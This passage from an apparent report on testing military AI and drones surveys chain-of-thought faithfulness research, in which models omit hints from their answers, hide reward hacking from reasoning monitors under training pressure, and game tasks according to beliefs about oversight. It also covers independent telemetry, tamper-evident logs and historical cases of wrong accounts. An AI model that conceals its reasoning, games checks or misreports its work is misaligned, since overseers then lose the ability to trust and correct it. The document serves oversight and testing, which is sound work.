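In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. He gave each model 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. In 10,276 of them, the model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested, and its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models, and model size made little difference.

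How often the reasoning acknowledged the hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. The rate was 79 per cent when the hint was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 54 per cent when it was a professor's opinion, and 36 per cent when the prompt claimed that the model had given the same answer before. The last two are the most worrying for a headquarters, because a planning agent there will constantly read senior officers' opinions and its own earlier assessments without anyone having planted them.

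These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, almost twice its score in Chen's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The grading method also affects the result. On identical text, the overall figure was 69.7 per cent when the reasoning had to depend on the hint, but 82.6 per cent when certain keywords counted as proof of acknowledgement. One model's figure rose from 68.3 to 98.9 per cent. The reasoning text can also sway an automated judge that reads it. If a contractor reports that an agent's explanations are "90 per cent faithful", testers therefore learn little until they know which hints and which judge produced the number.

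Young also searched the reasoning and the final answer, the part a user normally sees, separately for keywords. The table shows how often the reasoning and the answer each mentioned the hint, as a share of cases, for five of the models.

| Model | Reasoning | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
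| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |

Across all 12 models, the reasoning acknowledged the hint about 87.5 per cent of the time on average, and the answer about 28.6 per cent. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint and suppress it. That may go too far, since the prompt asked for a choice of one option and a short answer leaves out most things. But *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), a study of models that pass text through the same layers several times, found a similar gap even though the prompt asked for a brief explanation. In several examples, the reasoning openly connected the answer to the hint, but the final answer did not mention the connection. An army that buys a planning agent should therefore ask in the contract for access to the agent's reasoning as well as the summary on the commander's screen.

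The problem also occurs without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that answer "yes" to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", with a different argument each time. Testers can try this on any agent without special access. If the convoy agent argues that the north road is safer than the south road, and in a fresh session argues that the south road is safer, at least one argument did not produce its conclusion.

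*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (November 2026) found no consistent link between the faithfulness of a model's reasoning and the correctness of its answer, although less faithful answers tended to be more uncertain. An agent that picks the right road in every trial may therefore be doing so for reasons other than those it gives, and its actual reasons may not hold on different terrain.

### A penalty on written reasoning

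A developer who finds "I'll skip the check" in an agent's reasoning will be tempted to train the agent not to write such things. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that a small amount of this training can make agents more capable and better behaved, but that with too much, they learn to keep misbehaving and leave the intention out of their reasoning.

Google came across the same effect by accident in a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had also applied to the written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run and gives the details of the company's safety work on a new model, which Dragan and Popa (2026) presented in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, words associated with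 reward hacking became 61 per cent rarer, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

If those features fairly measure the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, about 89 were mentioned in the reasoning and 11 were not. By the end there were 126, of which 80 were mentioned and 46 were not. Someone who counted only the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have reported a 10 per cent fall in hacks, when the total had risen by a quarter and the number not mentioned had quadrupled.

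This is one small run, but the comparison run makes it good evidence about the cause. It also gives government testers a reason to ask the contractor whether training ever rewarded or penalised the text of the reasoning, even indirectly. The contractor may not know. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that training can put indirect pressure on the reasoning. For example, training that makes final answers look good can also change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

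### The case for reading the reasoning

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, nevertheless want developers to keep reasoning readable and to monitor it. Their main argument is that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has to use its text as working memory for any calculation with enough consecutive steps. For each piece of text the model produces, information passes through a fixed number of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can return to the early layers only if the model writes something down and reads it again. Models don't need the text for easier tasks but often use it anyway.

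Reading a model's reasoning has already proved useful. Models that exploit flaws in their tests or obey malicious instructions on a web page often reveal this in their reasoning, sometimes as bluntly as "Let's hack". OpenAI found that a second model could catch far more reward hacking by reading the reasoning than by watching actions and outputs alone. Korbak and colleagues add that the reasoning can expose faults in the test, such as a broken tool, a memorised question, or signs that the model has recognised the situation as a test. An army's testers would want to know all of this before counting the run as a success or a failure.

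METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued that the hint experiments had been too easy, because a model that can use a hint without written reasoning has no need to mention it. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR gave three models mathematics problems they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. Some of the 131 clues were themselves puzzles. In 21,272 runs with clues that a model could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

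They also built a detector, a language model that read the problem, the reasoning and the answer but not the clue. It caught 99.3 per cent of the runs that had used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2 per cent of those that hadn't. The reasoning often didn't mention the easy clues, but the detector did almost as well on them, presumably because an answer given without any working is suspicious in itself.

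Those are excellent figures, but the detector's results still need checking. Suppose an army uses this detector on 1,000 runs, in 10 of which the planning agent took a forbidden shortcut. The detector will catch all 10 or nearly all, but it will also flag 3.8 per cent of the other 990, which is about 38. Around four in five flags will therefore be false alarms. The detector is still a great help if the testers examine the flagged runs closely, because they have about 48 to examine instead of 1,000.

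Other work supports METR's distinction between easy and hard tasks. Dhoot, in *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, repeated an earlier experiment on 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them, but hardly ever did so when the hints required calculation. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise finds that task difficulty affects how much the answer depends on the reasoning.

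In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had an automated judge score five models' reasoning on hard problems for legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains every step needed to reach the answer). All the averages were between 95 and 99.9 per cent. But the researchers included only problems that the models had solved, so that confused reasoning would not distort the scores, and they did not test models that were trying to evade a monitor. The measure therefore excludes the kind of run that testers examine when they investigate a failed mission.

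Zaman and Srivastava (2025) also offer a more philosophical defence in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They argue that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false, because no short text can list everything that influenced a network. They studied three small models whose reasoning omitted the hint at least 80 per cent of the time. When they replaced such reasoning with three dots, one model's answer changed in 20 to 40 per cent of the cases where the hint was a professor's opinion, so the text had influenced some of its answers. When they sampled the reasoning 16 times, one model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning the professor at least once, though the other two stayed below 50 per cent. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or formatting.

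The distinction is sound, but it is less useful in practice for the convoy. A commander gets one explanation, not 16, and if it omits the factor that decided the route, it doesn't tell the commander what they needed to know. For testers, repeated sampling is an easy way to collect possible causes. If one attempt in ten mentions the brigade commander's note, they know to remove that note from the files in the next test.

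Many dangerous decisions in war are easy enough for a model to make without written reasoning, such as labelling a vehicle hostile or trusting a forged message. Korbak and colleagues accept that some harmful actions require little reasoning, and warn that harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety. They also expect that future models may be able to hide their reasoning, or may be designed to do more of it without words. In its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the opportunity to monitor written reasoning fragile and asks for standards to measure how monitorable it is. Developers may be able to keep reasoning readable by training for it, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) sets out a method for doing so.

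### From explanation to experiment

An explanation is much more useful when testers treat it as a prediction, because even a wrong one gives them a specific cause to rule out. Suppose the convoy agent avoids road B and gives a weak bridge as the reason. If the bridge is the cause, a stronger bridge should change the recommendation. The testers first rerun the case unchanged 20 times, because these systems can vary from run to run, and the agent avoids road B every time. They then raise the bridge's load limit in the agent's data, and it still avoids road B in 19 of 20 runs. When they restore the limit and delete the commander's note, it chooses road B in 17 of 20. The explanation was therefore wrong. At least in this scenario, the note was the main cause and the bridge was close to irrelevant.

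The same approach works on controllers that produce no words. If a heat map suggests that the truck stopped because of a shadow across the track, the testers can block the sun with a screen to remove the shadow, then drive the truck past again.

When researchers can't take a model's stated motives at face value, they can change what it believes and see whether its behaviour changes. *why do models task game* examines why models satisfy the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. The cause might be a crude habit or a mistaken attempt to do what the user wanted. The researchers showed that in one model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, the behaviour depended on beliefs about oversight, the grader's capability, and whether partial success would earn points, whereas a habit would not have responded to changes in those beliefs.

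Richard and colleagues describe a military version of this problem, in which a hypothetical command system reorders its priorities during a battle, either because new intelligence has arrived or because it has misread the commander's intent. The new priorities look the same in both cases, and an explanation that cites the new intelligence would fit both. Testers could check that explanation by replaying the battle without the intelligence. If the system reorders its priorities anyway, the explanation is wrong.

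Testers can use a self-report as a reason to start an inquiry, but should not rely on one to end it. If they investigate only the runs with suspicious reports, they will miss the failures that come with reassuring ones, and Google's training run shows that these failures can become more common while suspicious reports become rarer. Testers should therefore also pick some unflagged runs at random and investigate them just as thoroughly. They should check admissions too, since an agent can write that it will skip a safety check and then carry it out. The action trace will usually show within minutes what the agent did.

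The people who use these systems need the same caution but have less time for it. An officer with ninety seconds to approve a route cannot rerun the agent 20 times. Richard and colleagues cite research in which explanations made users rely on a system too much, especially when the explanations were demanding to read or only made the output seem more plausible. Testers can measure this effect beforehand by giving two groups of officers the same recommendations, some of them wrong, and showing the reasons to only one group. If that group approves more of the wrong recommendations, the explanations are making the officers' decisions worse.

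## What is independent telemetry and how is it collected?

A tester who doubts a system's own record of what happened needs a second one. The value of that second record depends on whether the system can alter it, whether it relies on the system's own sensors, and whether the developer controls it. Telemetry is fully independent only if none of these is true.

A system that can write to its own log can damage it by accident, for example by restarting in mid-air and overwriting the last ten seconds of data. A record that depends on the system's sensors repeats their errors. A developer who controls the instruments decides what they measure and which readings to discard as faulty. Even honest engineers tend to look harder for an instrument fault after a bad result than after a good one.

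| Source | Can the system alter it? | Does it use the system's sensors? | Does the developer control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range radar, cameras and target sensors | No | No | No |
| Range-owned recorder on the system's internal wiring | Not once the recorder has stored a message | Yes | No |
| Developer's internal logs | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Self-report | The system writes it | Yes | Yes |

Self-reports, such as status messages and explanations, are less reliable than internal logs because they add a step at which errors can enter. A log stores values that the software used, whereas a self-report is a summary of those values or a guess.

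The table ranks sources by independence, not accuracy. An independent position logger can be wrong, for example if it has fallen off its lorry, and a contractor's log may be accurate to the centimetre. Testers can only find out how accurate the contractor's log is by comparing it with a source higher in the table.

### Range instruments

A tracking radar sends out pulses and times their echoes. Half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light gives the drone's distance, and the antenna's angle gives its direction. A small error in the angle matters more at long range:

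sideways error = distance × angular error in radians

An angular error of 0.2 milliradians shifts the drone's measured position by 1 metre at a range of 5 kilometres and by 4 metres at 20 kilometres. Small drones near the ground are even harder to locate, because trees and hills also return echoes.

Cameras on motorised mounts also measure direction. Two of them placed a known distance apart can locate a drone where their lines of sight cross, unless there is fog. *Gimballed Tracking Mount Pointing Angle Qualification* describes mounts at the Tonopah Test Range in Nevada that staff can operate remotely. The mounts supply tracking data almost in real time, and analysts evaluate the test vehicle's position after the flight.

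A range can also attach its own positioning unit to the drone, usually a satellite receiver combined with motion sensors. GPS World's *Where Time and Space Meet* gives an uncertainty of 1 metre in position and 0.1 metres a second in velocity for one unit that the US Air Force used in flight tests, though those figures are old. The enemy's side needs units too, because even a perfect track of the drone would not show whether it was following a lorry if nobody tracked the lorries. *High-accuracy distributed sensor time-space-position information system for captive-carry field experiments* (1996), a thesis from the Naval Postgraduate School, points out that electronic warfare tests require the precise position of every moving object over time.

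Hit scoring measures how close a munition came to its target. With an inert practice round, range staff can film the impact or look for a hole. They can also calculate the miss distance from position data. The patent *Tracking system for providing position information* (2003) describes doing this with satellite receivers on the missile, on the target and at a ground site.

### Recording the data bus

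The components of an aircraft or drone exchange messages over shared wiring called a data bus. A recorder attached to the bus can copy every message without relying on the drone's logging software. If the drone's log contains an order to climb and the bus recording does not, the order never reached the motors. But the recorder also copies false messages, so if the satellite receiver sends out a wrong position, the recording will contain it.

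American ranges share a standard for this equipment, IRIG 106, named after the Inter-Range Instrumentation Group. The October 2024 edition, the Range Commanders Council's *Telemetry Standards* (2024), covers radio links, recorders and data formats. The council, whose 20 members include White Sands and NASA, strongly recommends the standard but does not claim that every range already meets it.

In 1987, according to the Range Commanders Council, the only way to record all the traffic on a standard military data bus was to spread it across several tracks of a tape recorder. The 1999 edition of the Council's *MIL-STD-1553 Acquisition Formatting Standard* chapter allowed for up to eight buses, though radio bandwidth and tape length would determine the actual number.

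Solid-state recorders replaced tape, but many recordings still used proprietary formats, each needing its own decoding software that was slow and expensive to write and check. The Range Commanders Council's *Digital Recording Standard* (2022) therefore sets out a common format. This also supports independence, because government analysts can open a recording with their own software instead of asking the contractor to decode it. The standard also requires a recorder to undo its internal processing when someone downloads the data, and it has separate rules for original and modified recordings. Some recorders have removable memory, which range staff could collect as soon as the drone lands.

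The Range Commanders Council's *IRIG 106 Chapter 10 Programmers' Handbook* (2020) lists the data such a recorder can store, including Ethernet traffic, video, position data and messages from the type of data bus used in cars and lorries. Ethernet recordings are the most useful of these for many new drones, because their cameras and computers communicate over ordinary network links.

### Lining up the records

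After a sortie, the analysts have a radar track, several videos, a bus recording and the drone's own log, each timed by its own clock. Before comparing positions, they have to make sure the positions refer to the same moment.

Aligning data in time is fairly easy within one recorder. DDC, a maker of data-bus electronics, describes a counter that ticks ten million times a second and gives all the recorder's channels the same time base. The counter measures only elapsed time, so the recording must also link it to a clock. According to the *ch10 handbook*, a time packet must come before any other changing data, so that software can convert ticks into clock time from the first measurement onwards. If the recorder instead stamps data with clock time directly, DDC calculates a worst-case error of 100 billionths of a second, during which even a missile moves much less than a millimetre.

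Larger errors arise before the data reach the recorder. If a camera takes 80 milliseconds to process and send a picture, and the recorder stamps the picture on arrival, a drone flying at 30 metres a second will appear 2.4 metres behind its true position. Analysts can measure such delays by filming a flash that goes off at a known time.

They then convert all positions to one coordinate system and estimate values between measurements, since the radar may give ten positions a second and the log only two. On a large aircraft they also have to allow for the distance between the instruments' antennas, so they need to know which way the aircraft was tilted.

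The remaining difference between the log and the radar may still come from a clock. Suppose a drone's clock runs half a second slow while it flies at 30 metres a second. Its log will put it 15 metres ahead of the radar track. A satellite receiver with a constant error of 15 metres to the east would produce the same difference on an eastbound flight, but the two faults look different once the drone turns round:

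| Drone's movement | Position in the log if the clock is slow | Position in the log if the receiver is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flying east | 15 m too far east | 15 m too far east |
| Hovering | Correct | 15 m too far east |
| Flying west | 15 m too far west | 15 m too far east |

Analysts also need to know how large a difference is worth investigating. If the errors of the two instruments are unrelated, they combine as

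combined uncertainty = √( log uncertainty² + radar uncertainty² )

If the log has an error of 4 metres and the radar 3, their combined error is 5 metres. A difference of 6 metres between them means very little, but one of 40 needs an explanation. The reference has to be considerably more accurate than the system it checks, or analysts can't tell which of the two caused an error. Inside GNSS's *Truth on the Range* (2012) describes how the US Air Force ordered a new reference system, up to seven times as accurate as the old one, because new navigation equipment was about to become as accurate as the old reference.

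The October 2011 trial of one part of that system is a good example of withholding reference data from a developer. The contractor, Locata, calculated the test aircraft's positions from its own data and submitted them before it saw the Air Force's reference positions. The only exceptions were four samples of about an hour each, which Locata received for preliminary checks and the Air Force excluded from its final analysis. In one of these samples, Locata's simpler method differed from the reference by 0.25 metres. That figure is weaker evidence than the full comparison because Locata had been given the correct positions for the sample.

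### How much a hit report is worth

In a hypothetical test, an armed drone uses practice munitions to attack 100 targets on a range. Hit scoring shows that it hits 60 and misses 40. The drone reports a hit after 95 per cent of its hits and 40 per cent of its misses, perhaps because it counts as a hit any attack in which the target filled its last camera picture.

| | Drone reports a hit | Drone reports a miss | Total |
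|---|---|---|---|
| Actual hits | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Actual misses | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 73 | 27 | 100 |

The drone reports a hit rate of 73 per cent, but the actual rate is 60 per cent. Of the 73 hits it reports, 57 are real, or 78 per cent. Those 57 are 95 per cent of the 60 actual hits. In the terms used in the glossary of the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the drone's precision, the share of its positive reports that are correct, is 78 per cent, and its recall, the share of actual hits that it reports, is 95 per cent. A contractor could truthfully advertise that the drone "recognises 95 per cent of its hits", but a commander who relied on its reports would leave 16 surviving targets alone and waste second munitions on 3 destroyed ones.

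The reports become still more misleading when an enemy interferes. If h is the actual hit rate, the claimed rate is

claimed rate = 0.95h + 0.40(1 − h) = 0.40 + 0.55h

Suppose a red team uses smoke, and the hit rate falls from 60 to 20 per cent. The drone now makes 19 true claims and 32 false ones, so its claimed hit rate falls only from 73 to 51 per cent. The smoke eliminated two-thirds of the hits, but claimed hits fell by less than a third. The drone's reporting is no worse than before, but there are now twice as many misses for it to misreport, so the share of its claims that are true has dropped to 37 per cent.

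Testers can rearrange the formula to correct the drone's reported hit rate, using h = (reported rate − 0.40) / 0.55, but only if both reporting rates stay the same. They may not stay the same under smoke, because smoke that hides the target may also hide a miss. If the true hit rate is 20 per cent and the drone now reports a hit after 60 per cent of its misses, it reports 67 hits in 100 attacks, and the correction gives a hit rate of 49 per cent. To discover the mistake, the testers would have to score hits independently under smoke, which would give them the hit rate directly.

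### When one false signal corrupts every record

False satellite signals are worse than smoke because they can cause both the miss and the false report. If they make the drone's receiver calculate a position 200 metres east of the true one, the drone flies until the receiver shows the target's coordinates and strikes the ground 200 metres west of the target. Its log shows that it arrived at the correct place. If the software counts any impact recorded within 5 metres of the target's coordinates as a hit, the drone also reports a hit.

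The bus recording and the internal planning data will match the log because all three took their position from the same receiver. Only an instrument that does not depend on that receiver, such as a radar or a camera at the target, can show where the drone went.

The range's own satellite equipment might not help. A positioning unit attached to the drone receives the same false signals, even though the drone cannot alter its data and the developer does not control it. Hit scoring based on satellite receivers could fail completely. If one transmitter sent false signals to the receivers on both the missile and the target, both could calculate the same position, and the calculated miss distance would be near zero. Satellite signals also carry the time, so a range that uses them to synchronise its recorders could lose that synchronisation.

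The Air Force's new reference system was meant to work when jamming blocks satellite signals. Locata's part of it uses ground transmitters instead, so false satellite signals should not mislead it either. Inside GNSS reports that the team set up ten transmitter sites at White Sands, including nine smaller ones that took 11 working days. The network stayed synchronised to within billionths of a second across 2,000 square kilometres. It needs that precision because it measures distance by timing radio signals, which travel 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second.

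Safety equipment can have the same weakness. Agte, Santos and Marzolf (2026), in *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy*, describe a device that ends a missile's flight if it crosses a boundary. They tested it on a crewed NASA aircraft in September 2025, and it issued the correct commands after boundary crossings and after a simulated loss of satellite positioning. But the device uses satellite positioning to detect crossings, and testing it with a lost signal doesn't show how it would respond to a false one. A range that plans to use false signals needs another way to tell when a vehicle has left the permitted area.

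### Cognitive instrumentation

A radar can show that a drone flew past a lorry without turning towards it, but not why. Cognitive instrumentation, which records the drone's internal data, can help testers find the cause. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook recommends building this instrumentation into the system so that it works in operation as well as in tests. It also recommends using the data to distinguish between coding errors, inadequate algorithms, insufficient training data and faulty sensors or hardware.

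The missed lorry could have any of these causes. If the stored camera picture is blurred, the testers should look at the lens. If the picture is sharp but the detector gave a lorry under netting a score of 0.1, the detector probably needs training on more pictures of netting. If the detector found the lorry but the planner never received the message, a programmer has probably made a mistake. If the planner received the message but always chooses the nearest vehicle, the method itself is wrong. Each fault needs a different repair, but the radar track would be identical in all four cases.

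Internal data are still not independent, because they come from the drone's own sensors and software. The developer usually decides which of thousands of variables to store, and a fault that disrupts the planner can also disrupt the code that writes its log. Testers can reduce these problems by sending the data over a one-way link to a recorder that the range owns, and by agreeing on the list of variables before the first flight. They can also check the log against events they cause themselves. For example, if they cover the camera lens for three seconds, the log should show an interruption in the view of the road.

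The Department of Defense guidebook warns that cognitive instrumentation adds complexity and cost, can produce an overwhelming amount of data, and may not make an AI component understandable. A recording of the detector's internal numbers is as hard to interpret as its weights. The guidebook names three existing tools for boundary searches, but for cognitive instrumentation it says that "resources are lacking" and refers readers to a 2019 paper on explainable AI. A programme manager who follows this advice will therefore have to pay someone to build most of the instrumentation.

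### Recording what software agents do

For a software agent that reads reports and sends orders over a network, testers need an action trace, a step-by-step record of what the agent did, because radar cannot observe those actions. Richard and colleagues argue that testers must judge the whole sequence, because an agent can give an acceptable final answer after taking an unsafe action or making an invalid tool call.

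An agent that writes its own trace may be able to alter it, so testers should have a separate gateway record every request between the agent and its tools. However, the gateway can't verify that what the tools return is accurate. If an agent orders fuel for a battalion and the ordering tool replies "done", the trace will contain a successful order even if the tool was faulty. The supply depot's own records, which neither the agent nor its developer can change, show whether the order arrived.

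A useful trace includes the full text of everything the agent read, since a web page or a database entry may have changed by the time anyone investigates. It also includes the model version, the settings and the contents of the agent's memory at the start of the run. If the trace omits the memory, investigators may not be able to see why two runs of the same software with the same instructions differed.

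Testers can check traces automatically with rules about the order of events. Richard and colleagues recommend such rules for systems whose wording varies from run to run. For the convoy agent, a rule might be "read the latest bridge report before recommending a road". A program can check that rule in thousands of traces, however the agent phrases its recommendations. A language model can judge less clear-cut questions, but Richard and colleagues cite a benchmark in which no such judge did well on every type of task. They also cite research in which rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the verdict.

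Even a complete trace leaves out whatever the agent never looked for. The hypothetical system tracks shipping to keep a battlefield picture up to date for Richard and colleagues, and it decides which sources to consult about gaps in that picture. If it doesn't notice a gap, its trace will contain no search and no sign of failure. In an exercise, testers can find such gaps by comparing the picture with their own list of every ship at sea.

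Records of data origin show where each piece of information came from, when, and whether it is an observation or an inference. Suppose a commander sees three reports that a bridge is down, one each from agents responsible for intelligence, supply and route planning. If all three are based on the same blurred drone photograph, the commander has only one weak source. Richard and colleagues warn that an error can gain authority each time an agent passes it on. If every summary keeps a label identifying the original photograph, a tester can trace the error back to it.

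With a good enough trace, testers can also replay a run. They restore the same model and memory, feed in the recorded tool results, and see whether the agent makes the same decision. A single mismatch proves little, because language models can give different outputs even with settings that users expect to remove all variation, so testers need to replay the run many times and count how often each decision occurs. The recording also has no results for requests the agent didn't make in the original run. If the agent originally asked for the weather but asks for a map in the replay, testers have to supply the map from a simulator.

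None of this is worth much if somebody can quietly edit the trace. A tamper-evident log makes changes detectable by means of a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of the text gives a different fingerprint, and it is not practical to find another text with the same one. Each entry's fingerprint depends on the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint of entry n = H( fingerprint of entry n − 1, text of entry n )

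If someone changes entry 40, the fingerprints of that entry and every later one change. An intruder who controls the whole computer could recalculate them all, so the logging program should send the latest fingerprint to a separate computer every minute or so. After that, nobody can alter or remove the earlier entries without creating a mismatch. The method protects entries only after they are written, so it cannot show that an entry was true or that the program recorded everything it should have.

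### What instruments cost a test

Instruments can change the system they measure. A recorder and battery weighing 150 grams add 10 per cent to the weight of a 1.5-kilogram drone, which shortens its flight time and makes it turn less sharply. A telemetry transmitter may interfere with the drone's own radios, or help a red team listening for signals to find the drone. Internal recording takes computing time and could delay the planner. Testers can fly some sorties with a dummy weight in place of the equipment, and others with neither, to see how much difference the equipment makes. If the difference is large, results from the instrumented drone may not apply to the drone without instruments.

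Radio links are too slow to carry all the data. Uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames a second takes about 1.5 billion bits a second, roughly 1,500 times the capacity of the standard military data bus that was hard to record in 1987. Compression reduces this greatly but can remove the faint details that misled the detector, so analysts need the exact pictures the detector received. A common compromise is to transmit positions, commands and warnings by radio and store the video on board. Analysts then still have the radio data if the drone burns and the stored video if the link fails.

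Telemetry links also tend to fail during the parts of a flight that testers most want to see. In the flight that Agte and colleagues report, the ground station received more than 99.99 per cent of the telemetry, equivalent to losing about a third of a second in an hour, but the gaps occurred when the aircraft banked and blocked its own antenna. A drone dodging an attack banks constantly, and a red team's jammer may block the telemetry along with the drone's control link. An analyst who leaves out the gaps will therefore tend to make the drone look better than it was. Testers may also be unable to change frequency at short notice, because traditional telemetry transmitters have fixed settings that engineers agree with the range's spectrum managers long before the flight.

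If everything does work, there may be too much data to examine. At the rate above, one camera produces about 450 gigabytes of video in a 40-minute sortie and 27 terabytes over 60 sorties. Analysts can have software flag the moments when the log doesn't match the radar or the drone changes target, then inspect those along with a random sample of the rest. In its *Director's Introduction*, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) asks for larger data warehouses and more automated collection and analysis.

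The same office wants operational testers involved early, so that programmes design systems with the necessary instruments. Adding a connector to the drone's data bus costs little during design, but adding one after production begins may require opening a sealed airframe and repeating its safety tests. The contract must also give the government the right to use the data.

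## What have independent records revealed when accounts were wrong?

A programme manager who is short of money may cut independent recordings, because most only confirm what everyone already thought. Some of the best arguments for keeping them come from four events in which confident accounts turned out to be wrong. Two involved weapons in combat, in 1988 and 1991, and the mistaken claims came from people. The other two took place in 2026, when AI models attacked real computers and people during cybersecurity exercises. Those exercises were not weapons tests, but investigators could closely compare the models' written reasoning with a log of their actions.

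### The descent of Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both airliners and the Iranian air force. The crew thought it was an F-14 fighter. The aircraft did not answer their radio warnings. In the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, a crew member began reporting that it was losing altitude, as an attacking aircraft might, and three others agreed with him. The ship fired two missiles, which hit Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board.

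The ship's air-defence system, Aegis, recorded on magnetic tape the signals it processed, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. The tapes showed the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code throughout. They also showed it flying far slower than the 450 knots the crew had estimated, according to an ABC report described in the Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says*.

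Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which compared the recorded data with the crew's testimony. The published version of its report, *Formal investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe writes that the sensor data were accurate and that the altitude reports were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. The error therefore arose very late, somewhere between the radar and the captain.

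The tapes came from the same radar the crew was using, so they were independent of the crew's memories but not of the ship. A better check came from the frigate USS Sides, whose own radar also showed the aircraft climbing. Officials told reporters that a second frigate, USS Montgomery, had seen it either climbing or flying level (Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending*). At the time, the Pentagon stressed that the radar on Vincennes was much more accurate than those on the frigates, but the Vincennes tapes later proved consistent with the frigates' reports. The captain of Sides had concluded before the shootdown that the aircraft was an airliner, but he didn't pass this on because he assumed Vincennes had better information.

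Nobody has fully explained why the crew reported a descent. In *The Fog of War*, an official Navy history, Cox (2018) attributes the report to a change in track numbers. Vincennes had first tracked the airliner as 4474, but the computer then switched it to 4131, the number that Sides was using, and gave 4474 to an American jet that was descending towards a distant aircraft carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, he received an answer that was correct for the jet but not for the airliner. *The Vincennes incident*, an article from the Naval Postgraduate School, presents this as only one possible explanation, and Crowe writes that the inquiry could not reconcile the crew's reports with the data.

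If Cox is right, analysts with the altitude data but no record of which number belonged to which aircraft could have shown that the crew was wrong, but not why. The F-14 identification probably had a similar cause. An operator had left his equipment set to query the area around the airport. It seems to have picked up a military signal from another aircraft there, which he attributed to the airliner.

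The tapes also did not show how much the altitude reports mattered. Crowe doubted that the reports determined the captain's decision, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship. Other officers blamed the captain's aggressiveness, and Iran still regards the shootdown as deliberate. Crowe had told the press that Vincennes was in international waters, but it had entered Iranian waters. The Navy knew this but removed it from the first public version of the report, so for some time outsiders could not use the inquiry to correct him.

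### Patriot's success rate

In the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army fired Patriot missiles at the Scud missiles that Iraq launched against Saudi Arabia and Israel. On 15 February, President George H. W. Bush told workers at the Patriot factory that Patriot had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds. After the war the Army claimed success against 80 per cent of the Scuds it had engaged over Saudi Arabia and 50 per cent over Israel, and in April 1992 it lowered these figures to 70 and 40 per cent. An Army general told a congressional committee that "intercepted" had meant only that a Patriot and a Scud crossed paths.

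The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, checked what evidence supported each claimed kill. In its September 1992 report, *Data Does Not Exist to Conclusively Say How Well Patriot Performed*, it found the strongest evidence, such as Patriot fragments in the wreckage of a Scud or radar data showing debris after a Patriot exploded, in only about 9 per cent of engagements. This figure is the share of engagements with strong evidence of success, though people sometimes quote it as Patriot's success rate. The true rate could have been higher.

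Much of the evidence is missing because American commanders in Saudi Arabia chose not to use portable data recorders, fearing that a recorder might shut the Patriot system down. Israeli data, which the Army received on 11 February, revealed a timing error that grew the longer a Patriot battery ran without a restart. On 25 February, a battery at Dhahran that had been running for more than 100 hours failed to engage a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software arrived the next day.

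Theodore Postol and George Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed television news footage of the engagements. They found no clear case of a Patriot destroying a warhead, and Postol told Congress in 1992 that the success rate could be far below 10 per cent and possibly zero. Neither the Army nor the manufacturer, Raytheon, controlled the cameras, so the footage was highly independent. But it was uncalibrated, since news crews do not survey their camera positions or record their zoom settings.

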